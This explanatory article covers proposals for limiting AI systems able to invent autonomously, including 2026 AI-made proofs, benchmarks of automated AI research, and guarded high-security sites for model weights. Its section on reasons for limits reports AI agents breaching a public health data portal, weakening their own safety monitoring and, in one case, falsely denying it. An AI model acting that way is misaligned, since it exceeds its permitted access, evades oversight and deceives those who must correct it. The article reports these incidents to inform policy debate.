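# Agreed limits on highly autonomous AI systems capable of invention, and who should set them

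## What autonomous invention is, and how close AI systems are to it

Autonomous invention means that an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces new and useful knowledge or designs without a person supplying the key steps. The product may be a mathematical proof, an attack on a code, a new material or a better AI system. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, used the phrase in a 2024 Noema interview, *Mapping AI’s Rapid Advance*, for an ability he expected a few very powerful computers in the United States and China to have eventually. AI systems have since proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics, and whether rival states should jointly limit such systems is now a practical question. A limit, or bound, here means a restriction on which AI systems people may build or run, or on what they may use them for, stated clearly enough for others to recognise a breach.

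### Models, weights and agents

Nearly all these systems run on large language models. A model is a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. What the function does depends on its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers set the weights through a training run. They start from random values and feed the model enormous quantities of text and other data, while a program adjusts the weights a little at a time to bring the output closer to what the developers want. Anyone who copies the final weights has the model.

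Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with the hardware can run or alter these open-weight models, and the developer cannot take them back. Schmidt remarked that such a release goes at once to every country, friendly or not.

The usual measure of a training run's size is the total number of arithmetic operations in it, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ of these a second at its peak, and about 40% of that, or 4×10¹⁴, in practice. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days would therefore perform about 3.5×10²⁶ FLOP. Many proposals to limit AI set their thresholds in FLOP.

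A model by itself answers a prompt and stops. An agent is a model inside a program that lets it run code, search the web or operate other software. The model reads the results and chooses what to do next, in a loop that may go on for days. One set of weights can drive thousands of agents at once if there are enough chips.

### Autonomy and invention

A highly autonomous system pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions with little or no human direction. A system is capable of invention if it can produce something that is both new and of some use. A system can have either property without the other.

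| | A person directs the work step by step | The system directs its own work |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new comes out | A translation program | An agent that books travel or keeps a company's servers running |
| Something new and useful comes out | A tool that invents on request: a chemist asks for candidate molecules, tests one and asks again | A system that receives a goal, works for days to its own plan and returns with a proof, an attack or a design |

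A chemist using an inventive tool sees each step and can stop at any of them, and the work goes only as fast as the chemist. An agent that doesn't invent can do damage, but mostly of kinds that defenders have seen before. When a system both directs its own work and invents, nobody chose the steps, nobody has seen the result before, and the amount of such work depends more on the supply of chips and electricity than on the supply of experts. Such a system is also harder to test because, as Schmidt observed, its makers can ask a new model all the old questions but won't think to ask about something it has discovered itself.

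The definition leaves room for disagreement about what counts as a key step and whether it matters that a person chose the problem. The events of 2026 are relevant to both questions.

### The inventions of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics until 20 November 2026. On that day Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he and the company's model, Claude, had found together. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that this is likely more Lean than humans have ever written. The experts who maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later (*Lean verification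 of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Rubinstein separately compiled all 175,187 files and confirmed that the theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

So the proof is correct, but it is harder to establish who did what. Alpöge says he was combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). The accompanying timeline covers about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of large claims for AI, concluded that a brilliant mathematician had driven the process and that current AI could not have done it alone (Marcus (2026), *Levent Alpöge has solved the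 Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*). Only a run without Alpöge could test whether AI could have done it alone. But by Alpöge's account, a person supplied at least one key step, the choice of analogy, so the proof is a joint invention, not an autonomous one.

The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture comes closer. The conjecture, open since 2008, concerns how far quantum computers can outperform ordinary ones on random inputs. If a quantum computer reads its input T times, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2T. The conjecture was that any such polynomial whose value varies appreciably has at least one influential bit, meaning one that noticeably changes the value when flipped. An ordinary computer can then imitate the quantum one by reading influential bits one after another until the value hardly varies, at which point it knows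 the answer. The number of reads grows only as a fixed power of T, so quantum computers have no exponential advantage on yes-or-no questions about random data.

Physical Superintelligence (PSI), a startup, gave the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture to its research system, which ran on copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the system had a complete proof on the third day, that the Lean proof checker accepted it, and that the system then improved the result twice while working on related problems. *PSI称用Anthropic未公开模型3天证明量子计算重要猜想，成果尚待独立审查* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that AI models produced the mathematical statements, the first draft of the paper and the formal proof, and that David Turturean, who built the system, reviewed the paper and takes responsibility for its correctness. People chose the problem,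 and the proof draws on several mathematicians' earlier ideas, as most human proofs do.

Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, wrote that he did not know how much of the work to credit to PSI's own software and how much to the underlying model (Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*), a distinction that matters for any limit on models.

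People gave the least direction in a release by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 6 October 2026 it posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, and the next day it withdrew three of the manuscripts over a sign error, Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (October 2026). The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, Mowshowitz wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026). It therefore solved or made progress on roughly one problem in eleven, and for most of those a person supplied little more than the question.

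The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about whether certain optimisation tasks are hard even to approximate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for many years, found that it centred on a "completely new bizarre code" unlike those used in the field. Aaronson reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* the day after the release that humans still understood almost none of the proofs.

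In all these cases a person chose the problem, but a smaller result from the summer shows that this isn't always necessary. An Anthropic employee asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. The model failed, but along the way it improved a longstanding lower bound on the fraction of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis, which nobody had asked it to do (Anthropic, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, 2026). TechSpot reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, took this as evidence that AI can do research and not merely solve problems people give it.

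Outside pure mathematics the record is shorter, but it includes one result of clear practical importance. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures, designed to withstand quantum computers. It had come through two years of expert review but had not yet been deployed. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, so halving it from 128 to 64, for example, cuts the attacker's work from about 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

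Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but no comparable tool can establish whether a discovery is new or who made it. Both questions arise in a case from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, October 2026). He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had steered the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists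 cannot read them (*Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, *The New York Times*, September 2026). As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do.

The cases support a fairly strong conclusion about mathematics and a weaker one about other fields. When a computer can check the answer, AI systems already supply the key steps of major results, sometimes given only a statement of the problem.

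### AI systems that do AI research

A better AI system is also an invention, and potentially the most consequential one, because it could speed up all the others. AI research automation means AI systems designing and training their successors. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is meant to measure how well a researcher with a fixed problem designs experiments and draws conclusions from them, which is one part of that work.

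They wrote eight open-ended tasks of the kind that AI companies work on, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, which they call the Researcher, only describes experiments in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports the results. The Coder is the same in every run, so differences in programming skill don't affect the comparison. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Forty hours on one H100 is about 6×10¹⁹ FLOP, some six million times less than the hypothetical training run above.

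The models were compared with 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. The experts were each paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours. They had the same Coder and budgets as the models, but were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best human attempt became the standard. The score is a ratio of computing times, so a model that needs 20 chip-hours to match what the expert achieved in 40 is twice as efficient.

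The best of the 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Among leading models, this efficiency ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

There are several reasons to doubt that this marks the arrival of the automated AI researcher. Improvement in the quality of the final result, as opposed to the speed of reaching it, has not accelerated, and quality doubles only about every 14.6 months. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, so that the models had to work out what success meant, the efficiency of the two models they tried fell by half or slightly more, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also sorted 540 of the models'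 final submissions by originality and found none with a structural component that was new to the literature, nor did they find any among about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. None of the human submissions met that standard either, so forty chip-hours may be too little for anyone to invent much.

TasteVal also leaves out the choice of what to work on. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better and comparing their answers with the firm preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for random guessing.

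A leading company's account of its own AI research, if accurate, is better evidence than any benchmark. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's October safety report on the model of that name, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, though the laboratory was automating some components. *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and that the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and more organisational investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a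 major factor in its recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026)).

The two statements conflict less than they appear to. Kavukcuoglu was speaking of AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, and a person could still have a hand in most of the changes. A large gain in one part of the work can also make the whole only a little faster. Suppose that experiments take up 40% of a project's time. Running them 2.3 times as efficiently would cut that to about 17% of the original total and the whole project to 77%, making it about 30% faster. A laboratory that was also struggling with harder problems might not notice. Still, the report and the interview were seven or eight weeks apart, and one important measure in the field doubles every three months, so the change of tone could reflect a real change in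 the facts. Outsiders don't have the figures to tell whether it does.

### Why people want limits

Some inventions have military value, most of which is lost once the other side learns of them. The HAWK attack became public because a company chose to publish it. A state that found a comparable flaw in a system its rivals rely on would have strong reason to keep it secret. The rivals know this, so they have reason to worry about what that state's AI systems may already have found.

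A related fear is that people will misuse inventions they could never have made themselves. In the Noema interview, Schmidt described Western computer scientists warning their Chinese counterparts of terrorism, biological weapons and cyberattacks, and said the conversations he took part in were largely about biological and cyber threats. The HAWK work cost a hundred thousand dollars, which is a lot for an individual but very little for a criminal organisation, and it needed only one researcher alongside the model.

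Another worry is that a system may cause harm even when no user intends it. By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune (*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...*, October 2026). In one, an agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, but the government didn't learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, November 2026). Later in October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI told ABC News that this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying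 explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, October 2026).

The nineteen cases show that agents in ordinary use sometimes take consequential actions that nobody asked for, and that months can pass before the people affected hear of it. They mean little as a rate, since the number of runs without incident must be enormous. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named two developments as signs that it was time to panic: AI agents breaking out of containment and AI solving the great open problems of mathematics. He holds that both have now happened.

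The last common reason for limits is AI research that speeds itself up. Schmidt explained the idea at a conference whose transcript The Singju Post (2026) published in March. In his example, a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers switches on an AI that can do their job, and soon has perhaps a million AI researchers, limited only by electricity. Progress then accelerates towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Schmidt said people in San Francisco believe this will happen within two to three years, but that recursive self-improvement itself was "not happening yet".

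After the Riemann proof, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, reasoned that the methods behind it should work for anything with a definite test, including making better AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing a huge stock of uranium enriched to 15%, which is not yet weapons-grade but comes from a production line that might soon get there. The analogy assumes that AI research is as easy to test as a proof, and TasteVal's trial with hidden scoring gives some reason to doubt that. The failure to forecast the proof is harder to dismiss. Mowshowitz noted that in July the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was for a solution of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and that days before the announcement it was still 2035. Some forecasters seldom update their numbers, as he acknowledges, but governments that wait to agree on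 limits until the danger is plainly near may still get very little notice.

There are four main positions on what they should do. One would allow the strongest systems to exist, but only in high-security sites with restricted access. Another would ban building them until there is good evidence that they are safe. A third would let development continue up to a shared ceiling, with each state inspecting the other's data centres to check compliance. The fourth rejects binding limits between rivals, on the ground that whoever obeyed them would lose the advantage to whoever did not.

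## The case for keeping the strongest systems in guarded facilities

Schmidt's proposal in the 2024 Noema interview began as a forecast. He suspected that the few computers capable of autonomous invention would be so powerful that neither the United States nor China would want its competitors to have them, or its own citizens to use them without permission. The machines would be kept on army bases, powered by a nuclear source and surrounded by barbed wire and machine guns, while many weaker systems stayed in general use.

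### Schmidt's argument

Schmidt's forecast rests on an argument about who gets hold of inventions. He said that all technology can serve good and bad ends, and that some people will use it to hurt others. He expected the leading Western companies to behave tolerably well, since they fear lawsuits and will eventually face tight regulation, but he worried that nobody would regulate the rest. The spread of the more powerful systems therefore needs to be limited, and the simplest way to do that is to keep them in fenced, guarded facilities.

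He wanted safety agreements for training powerful systems, and pointed to biology, where laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels depending on how dangerous the organism is. He also wanted each state to tell the other before training anything completely new at the frontier, which he called a no-surprise rule. All of this had to bind both states, because guarding American facilities would not protect against a runaway agent in China. In his example, the agent gets access to a weapon and launches it, thinking it is playing a game.

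The no-surprise rule is modelled on missile testing. The major nuclear powers track and acknowledge ballistic missile launches, Schmidt said, so that nobody mistakes a test for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union formalised part of this practice in 1988, agreeing to announce each long-range missile launch at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch area and the expected area of impact. An equivalent notice for AI might give the site, start date and planned compute of a training run. Jaworek, of the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that Schmidt gave another reason at a forum there, which is that the other side might detect a secret test anyway and react to it.

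Training runs are harder to detect than missile launches, which weakens the comparison between them. Satellites pick up a launch within moments, so a state that fails to announce one gets caught, whereas a training run looks from outside much like any other work in a busy data centre. To be useful, the rule would also have to cover very large uses of finished models. OpenAI's model produced its October manuscripts after training, so a rule about new training runs wouldn't have required notice of that work. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI and an incident channel, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). But news of an incident comes after the event, and Schmidt's rule requires notice beforehand.

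Schmidt has since described the idea in more detail and become less sure of it. In a July 2025 interview, transcribed in The Singju Post's *What Artificial Superintelligence Will Actually Look Like* (2025), he imagined ten leading models in five to ten years, with five in the United States, three in China and two elsewhere, though he said he was making these numbers up. Each model would occupy a data centre drawing several gigawatts, and governments would in some way have nationalised them all. He compared these sites to an American plutonium store he had visited, a base inside another base with even more machine guns. He thought the arrangement would be stable because everyone would know where the sites were and one president could telephone another about them.

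Keeping the strongest systems in guarded facilities depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous buildings. Schmidt's example was a cluster of 200,000 chips in Memphis, Tennessee, which he priced at about $10 billion, and he said that if this was the future, "then we're okay". He said nobody had a way to control AI if a small server could do the same work. According to the transcript, he also doubted that the ten sites would contain the technology, because each would give rise to hundreds, and eventually millions, of smaller models that were nearly as intelligent.

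Schmidt's account of the rivalry has also become darker. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a warning from Schmidt, Alexandr Wang and Dan Hendrycks that a "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence could backfire, and their proposal for a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. In June, Fortune (2025) reported a scenario from one of his speeches, in which a state about six months behind realises that it may never catch up and has to consider bombing its rival's data centres. In 2024 he had put China about two years behind. On 22 October 2026, according to China Daily's *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月 未来全球多数国家或用中国模型* (2026), he put it about six months behind, the same gap as in his bombing scenario. He added that the competition is not zero-sum and that the two countries should talk and cooperate.

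Schmidt has a financial interest in this question. In its report on the Noema interview, Data Center Dynamics noted that he had invested heavily in defence startups and still held billions of dollars in shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company. He has also started a data centre company, and in October 2026 Fortune reported that his stake in Anthropic had brought him a $20 billion windfall. Guarded sites would bring business to some of these firms and restrict others, so it's hard to say whether he would gain or lose overall.

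Part of the forecast has already proved wrong, since private companies now run AI systems capable of autonomous invention. Even a startup, PSI, has had access to one. The argument for guarded facilities therefore needs a higher threshold than the ability to invent. Guarding would be required for systems whose inventions are dangerous in the wrong hands, such as new attacks on widely used codes. Anthropic drew roughly this line when it restricted the release of Claude Mythos.

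### RAND's five security levels

How much security a facility needs depends on who is trying to break in. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, worked this out for model weights, because they hold nearly everything expensive about a model in one file. Training takes vast amounts of computing power and data, but running a stolen model takes only some chips and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND estimated costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. The thief can also ignore the developer's restrictions on its use.

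RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. They listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They then defined five security levels, each meant to defeat a particular class of attacker. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

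| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door without choosing a target | Multifactor login, basic staff training |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
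| 4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups, which can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, hardware limits on the rate of output, four independent layers |
| 5 | Most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone who enters, eight independent layers |

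The definitions are worded more cautiously at the higher levels. A system at level 1 can "likely" thwart its attackers, while one at level 5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed widely about levels 4 and 5. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

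The difference between levels 3 and 5 matters most for Schmidt's argument. Eight of the 38 methods of theft are probably feasible for states but not for criminals or insiders. Level 3 should be enough to keep dangerous systems from terrorists, and a well-run company could reach it without military guards. But Schmidt also wanted to keep them from rival governments, which requires level 5.

### What a level 5 site would contain

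In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out a first draft of a standard for such a guarded facility, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI. They plan for an attack by about 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who work for several years and spend up to $1 billion.

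The building would follow the rules that American intelligence agencies use for rooms holding their most secret material. Each entrance has a vestibule that stops anyone slipping in behind an authorised person. Shielding prevents listeners outside from picking up the equipment's radio emissions, which can reveal what it is computing. The internal network has no outside connections, except for encrypted lines that may link it to other sites of the same standard.

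The most sensitive models run only in smaller zones inside that network, called weight enclaves. Each enclave stays within one building and runs only code that staff have tested and signed. The chips decrypt data internally and encrypt it again before it leaves them, so someone who takes over the host computer still can't read the weights. Only people with the highest of five grades of vetting may enter without an escort, and they go in pairs.

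The most unusual defence is a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave per second. If a model's weights filled two terabytes and the line out carried 10 kilobytes a second, copying them would take more than six years. The model could still answer questions far faster than anyone could read the replies, because 10 kilobytes holds over 1,500 words of English. The limit works even if every other defence has failed, as long as nobody can carry out a disk. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought them extremely useful, with almost no drawbacks, while others thought them ineffective and a serious hindrance to legitimate work.

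Powering these facilities is a separate problem. In March 2026 Schmidt said that the standard new data centre was half a mile long and drew about 400 megawatts, and that a gigawatt's worth of data centres and equipment cost about $50 billion (The Singju Post, 2026). The small modular reactor he had mentioned the year before would supply 300 megawatts, too little for one such data centre, and would not start until 2030. The first guarded sites would therefore probably have to rely on ordinary power stations.

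Isolated AI systems already exist. In 2024, Microsoft confirmed that it had overhauled a data centre in Iowa to run a model for US intelligence agencies with no connection to outside networks, according to Data Center Dynamics. But it's easier to run a finished model in isolation than to build new ones there, because research needs a steady supply of outside data and software. Any of that material may contain a hidden attack, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to detect one planted by a sophisticated adversary.

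They also leave open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the state's help, and whether anyone can secure long-distance lines between sites against a determined government. If the lines can't be secured, staff would have to carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted disks, which might rule out training one model across several sites. Hardware is another obstacle, because Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the host computer's processor for their protection, and commercial designs aren't meant to withstand physical attack. New security features take years to reach a chip, so developers have to ask for them long before they need them.

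The Task Force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach level 5 within six months of deciding to do so. The US government is also working on standards, and in July Guo and Tomlinson (2026) produced a first draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations, written in response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centres. The agenda for a workshop that month listed Thiergart presenting the level 5 design and RAND presenting a standard for level 3 (NIST, 2026). The industry was still working out how to keep out criminals and its own employees, which suggests that sites able to keep out a major state are some way off.

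This timetable is tight, because even if everything goes to plan, the sites would be ready at about the time they became necessary. The main customer Thiergart and colleagues have in mind is a laboratory close to fully automating AI research, and they note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

### How far the biosafety comparison goes

In biology, biosafety level 1 is for microbes not known to make healthy adults ill, and level 4 is for viruses such as Ebola and Marburg, which staff handle in sealed cabinets or in full-body suits with their own air supply. Most research happens at the lower levels, at modest cost. Much of this would carry over to AI. The strictest rules would apply to a few systems, staff would need training and approval to work with them, and the dangerous work would continue under supervision. Strict containment also doesn't require a secret site,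 since most level 4 laboratories are at known addresses.

Biologists base their levels on the organism, while RAND bases its levels on the attacker. To use RAND's levels as Schmidt suggests, someone has to decide which models need which level, and AI companies have begun to do this in their safety policies. This is harder than the biologist's decision, because a virologist usually knows what is in a sample before choosing a laboratory, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only after training it, and then only in part. The cautious course would be to train every frontier model at a high security level and move it to a lower one once tests had shown that this was safe, though this would keep many harmless models under tight security, at least for a while.

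Model weights are harder to contain than a virus. A virus can copy itself, but someone has to carry it out and keep it alive. Weights are a file, and a thief who copies them leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice. The techniques used to build a model are even harder to contain. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of it. Restricting a site's network connections doesn't stop researchers from taking what they know with them when they leave.

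The comparison with a virus laboratory is weakest when it comes to what has to leave the building. A laboratory can publish its findings without releasing the virus, but a guarded AI site exists to produce inventions, and some of those are themselves dangerous. Inventions are also small enough to send out quickly. If the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof average 50 bytes each, the proof is 850 megabytes and would pass through the 10-kilobyte-per-second line in about a day. A paper describing an attack like the one on HAWK might take a minute or two. The limit that holds back the weights for six years would therefore hardly slow the inventions, so people would have to examine each one and decide whether to release it. They might not understand it well enough to judge, just as almost nobody understood OpenAI's October proofs at first.

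Biologists have faced a version of this problem. In 2011 an American advisory board asked two scientific journals to withhold details of experiments that had made bird flu spread between ferrets, and after months of argument both papers appeared in 2012. Knowing the laboratories' biosafety level was not enough to decide whether to publish. A guarded AI site would also need an office to decide which outputs to release, and that office would have far more to read than the board did. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a rival can use a model's answers to train an imitation of it, so the office's staff would also have to consider outputs in bulk.

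### Three ways to run such a site

The version closest to present practice leaves the site in a company's hands and adds state protection. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research. They argue that AI companies face state threats that no company can handle alone, and that governments should share secret intelligence with them, help vet their staff and pay for security that no firm has a commercial reason to buy alone. Several of the authors work for Irregular, which sells AI security services and could profit from these recommendations, and they disclose this.

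A company has commercial reasons to resist this version. An isolated model can't serve customers over the internet, and RAND's level 5 exempts models in production from full isolation. Thiergart and colleagues reply that the most advanced models will increasingly be valuable for the research they do inside the laboratory. That may well be true, but strict isolation slows work down, and a company that adopts it alone may fall behind one that doesn't. A former OpenAI researcher told Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who investigated the question for a year, that he guessed his old employer knew about the spying and had decided to tolerate it for this reason.

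*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines a national project to build superintelligence. The idea had reached a wide public in June 2024 through *Situational Awareness*, an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the company had dismissed. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence might arrive before the end of the decade and that a few alarming demonstrations or accidents would alert the national security agencies. After that, measures that had seemed outrageous, up to nationalising the research, would become acceptable. He expected some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Also in 2024, an official US commission on relations with China recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AI.

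Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, AI researchers and data centre builders. They conclude that existing sites can't be made safe enough, and that a new data centre is needed with security designed in from the start. One reason is that key components of American data centres come from China, where someone could tamper with them, and most AI chips come from Taiwan. Moving this production to the United States would take years. They also regard the many Chinese nationals at American laboratories as a risk, so a site that followed their advice might lose some of the people best able to build the models.

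They say China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. Much of their evidence is testimony from unnamed people, which outsiders can't check, but they also cite public cases, such as that of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese firms. If they are right, racing ahead without better security mainly helps China, because the Chinese government may learn what an American company has discovered before the US government does.

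The third version is a single laboratory that the rival states run together. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. MAGIC would be a highly secure institution with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else, leave narrower AI alone and share the benefits among themselves. The proposal does not address how to get states to agree to the ban.

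People often call such a plan a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The name fits the shared cost and the international staff, but CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires it to make its results generally available. A guarded laboratory would have to withhold many of its results, and its members would join largely because its discoveries might have military value.

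Level 5 is designed to keep out the world's most capable intelligence agencies, but a joint laboratory would be owned by their governments. American and Chinese staff would both work with the weights, or at least with the methods for producing them. The main danger would shift from a break-in to a member state taking the know-how home and starting again in secret, so the laboratory could be no more trustworthy than the ban on work outside it.

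The company site is the easiest of the three to achieve, since engineers are already designing one and it needs no treaty or nationalisation. A national project could draw on more money and better counterintelligence, but it would look far more threatening. The joint laboratory addresses the rivalry most directly, but only states that had already overcome most of their distrust could found it.

### Objections

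Critics of secrecy can point out that outsiders could check the Riemann proof, and HAWK's designers could withdraw their scheme, only because Anthropic published the work. If the work had been done on an army base, these things might not have happened. Mistakes would also be easier to hide there, and an employee who reported one might go to prison for disclosing secrets.

Defenders of guarded sites can answer that the companies are already secretive. According to Harris and Harris, some laboratories have tried to stop their researchers from talking to the government, and China may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than the US government does. Schmidt himself proposed that private companies act as verifiers, with AI doing much of the checking. The state could give these inspectors access to the site and release proofs that anyone can check without seeing the model. This is a fair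 answer for officials, but it does much less for the public, which would depend on inspectors whose continued access required the consent of the state they were inspecting.

Guarded sites would also give a few people a great deal of power, and tighter security would concentrate it further. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Harris and Harris recognise the danger, and want safeguards like the nuclear chain of command so that no person or group can use the technology unchecked. That model is an odd choice because in the United States the president has sole authority to order a nuclear launch. Nuclear weapons also have only one use, which no president has ordered since 1945. People would use a superintelligent system every day, for purposes from weapons design to economic policy, and a safeguard built around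 a single order wouldn't cover most of those uses. Wider access to weaker models would help, as would the "offramp" that Harris and Harris propose for bringing the benefits to ordinary Americans, but someone would still have to decide who gives the strongest system its instructions.

A rival that sees its competitor's best AI moving onto a military base has good reason to suspect a weapons programme. Under Harris and Harris's proposal, that suspicion would be correct, because they want the project to help disrupt similar projects abroad. Schmidt's answer is that each side should know where the other's sites are, announce new training in advance and be able to telephone when worried. That could prevent a misunderstanding, but it would not reassure a leader who correctly believes that the other side is about to gain a permanent advantage. Disclosing the sites' locations would also make them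 easier to hit with missiles, and the possibility of sabotage is one of the main arguments against a national project. Letting the rival's auditors inside, as in the licensed "whitesites" of a later proposal, would offer more reassurance, but it would also bring foreign specialists close to the secrets that the guards are there to protect.

Supporters of slower development raise a different objection, that a guarded site doesn't by itself slow a race. It restricts where a system runs and who may use it, but not how capable its owners make it. Better security could even speed up the race, since a state that expects to keep its discoveries has more reason to fund them. It could also slow the race, because a leader whose work nobody can steal can use some of its lead to work on safety, which isn't possible if its weights leak within weeks. Which effect is stronger depends on how the leader sees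 its rival. Harris and Harris want careful work on whether people can control the system, but they also speak of an imperative for speed.

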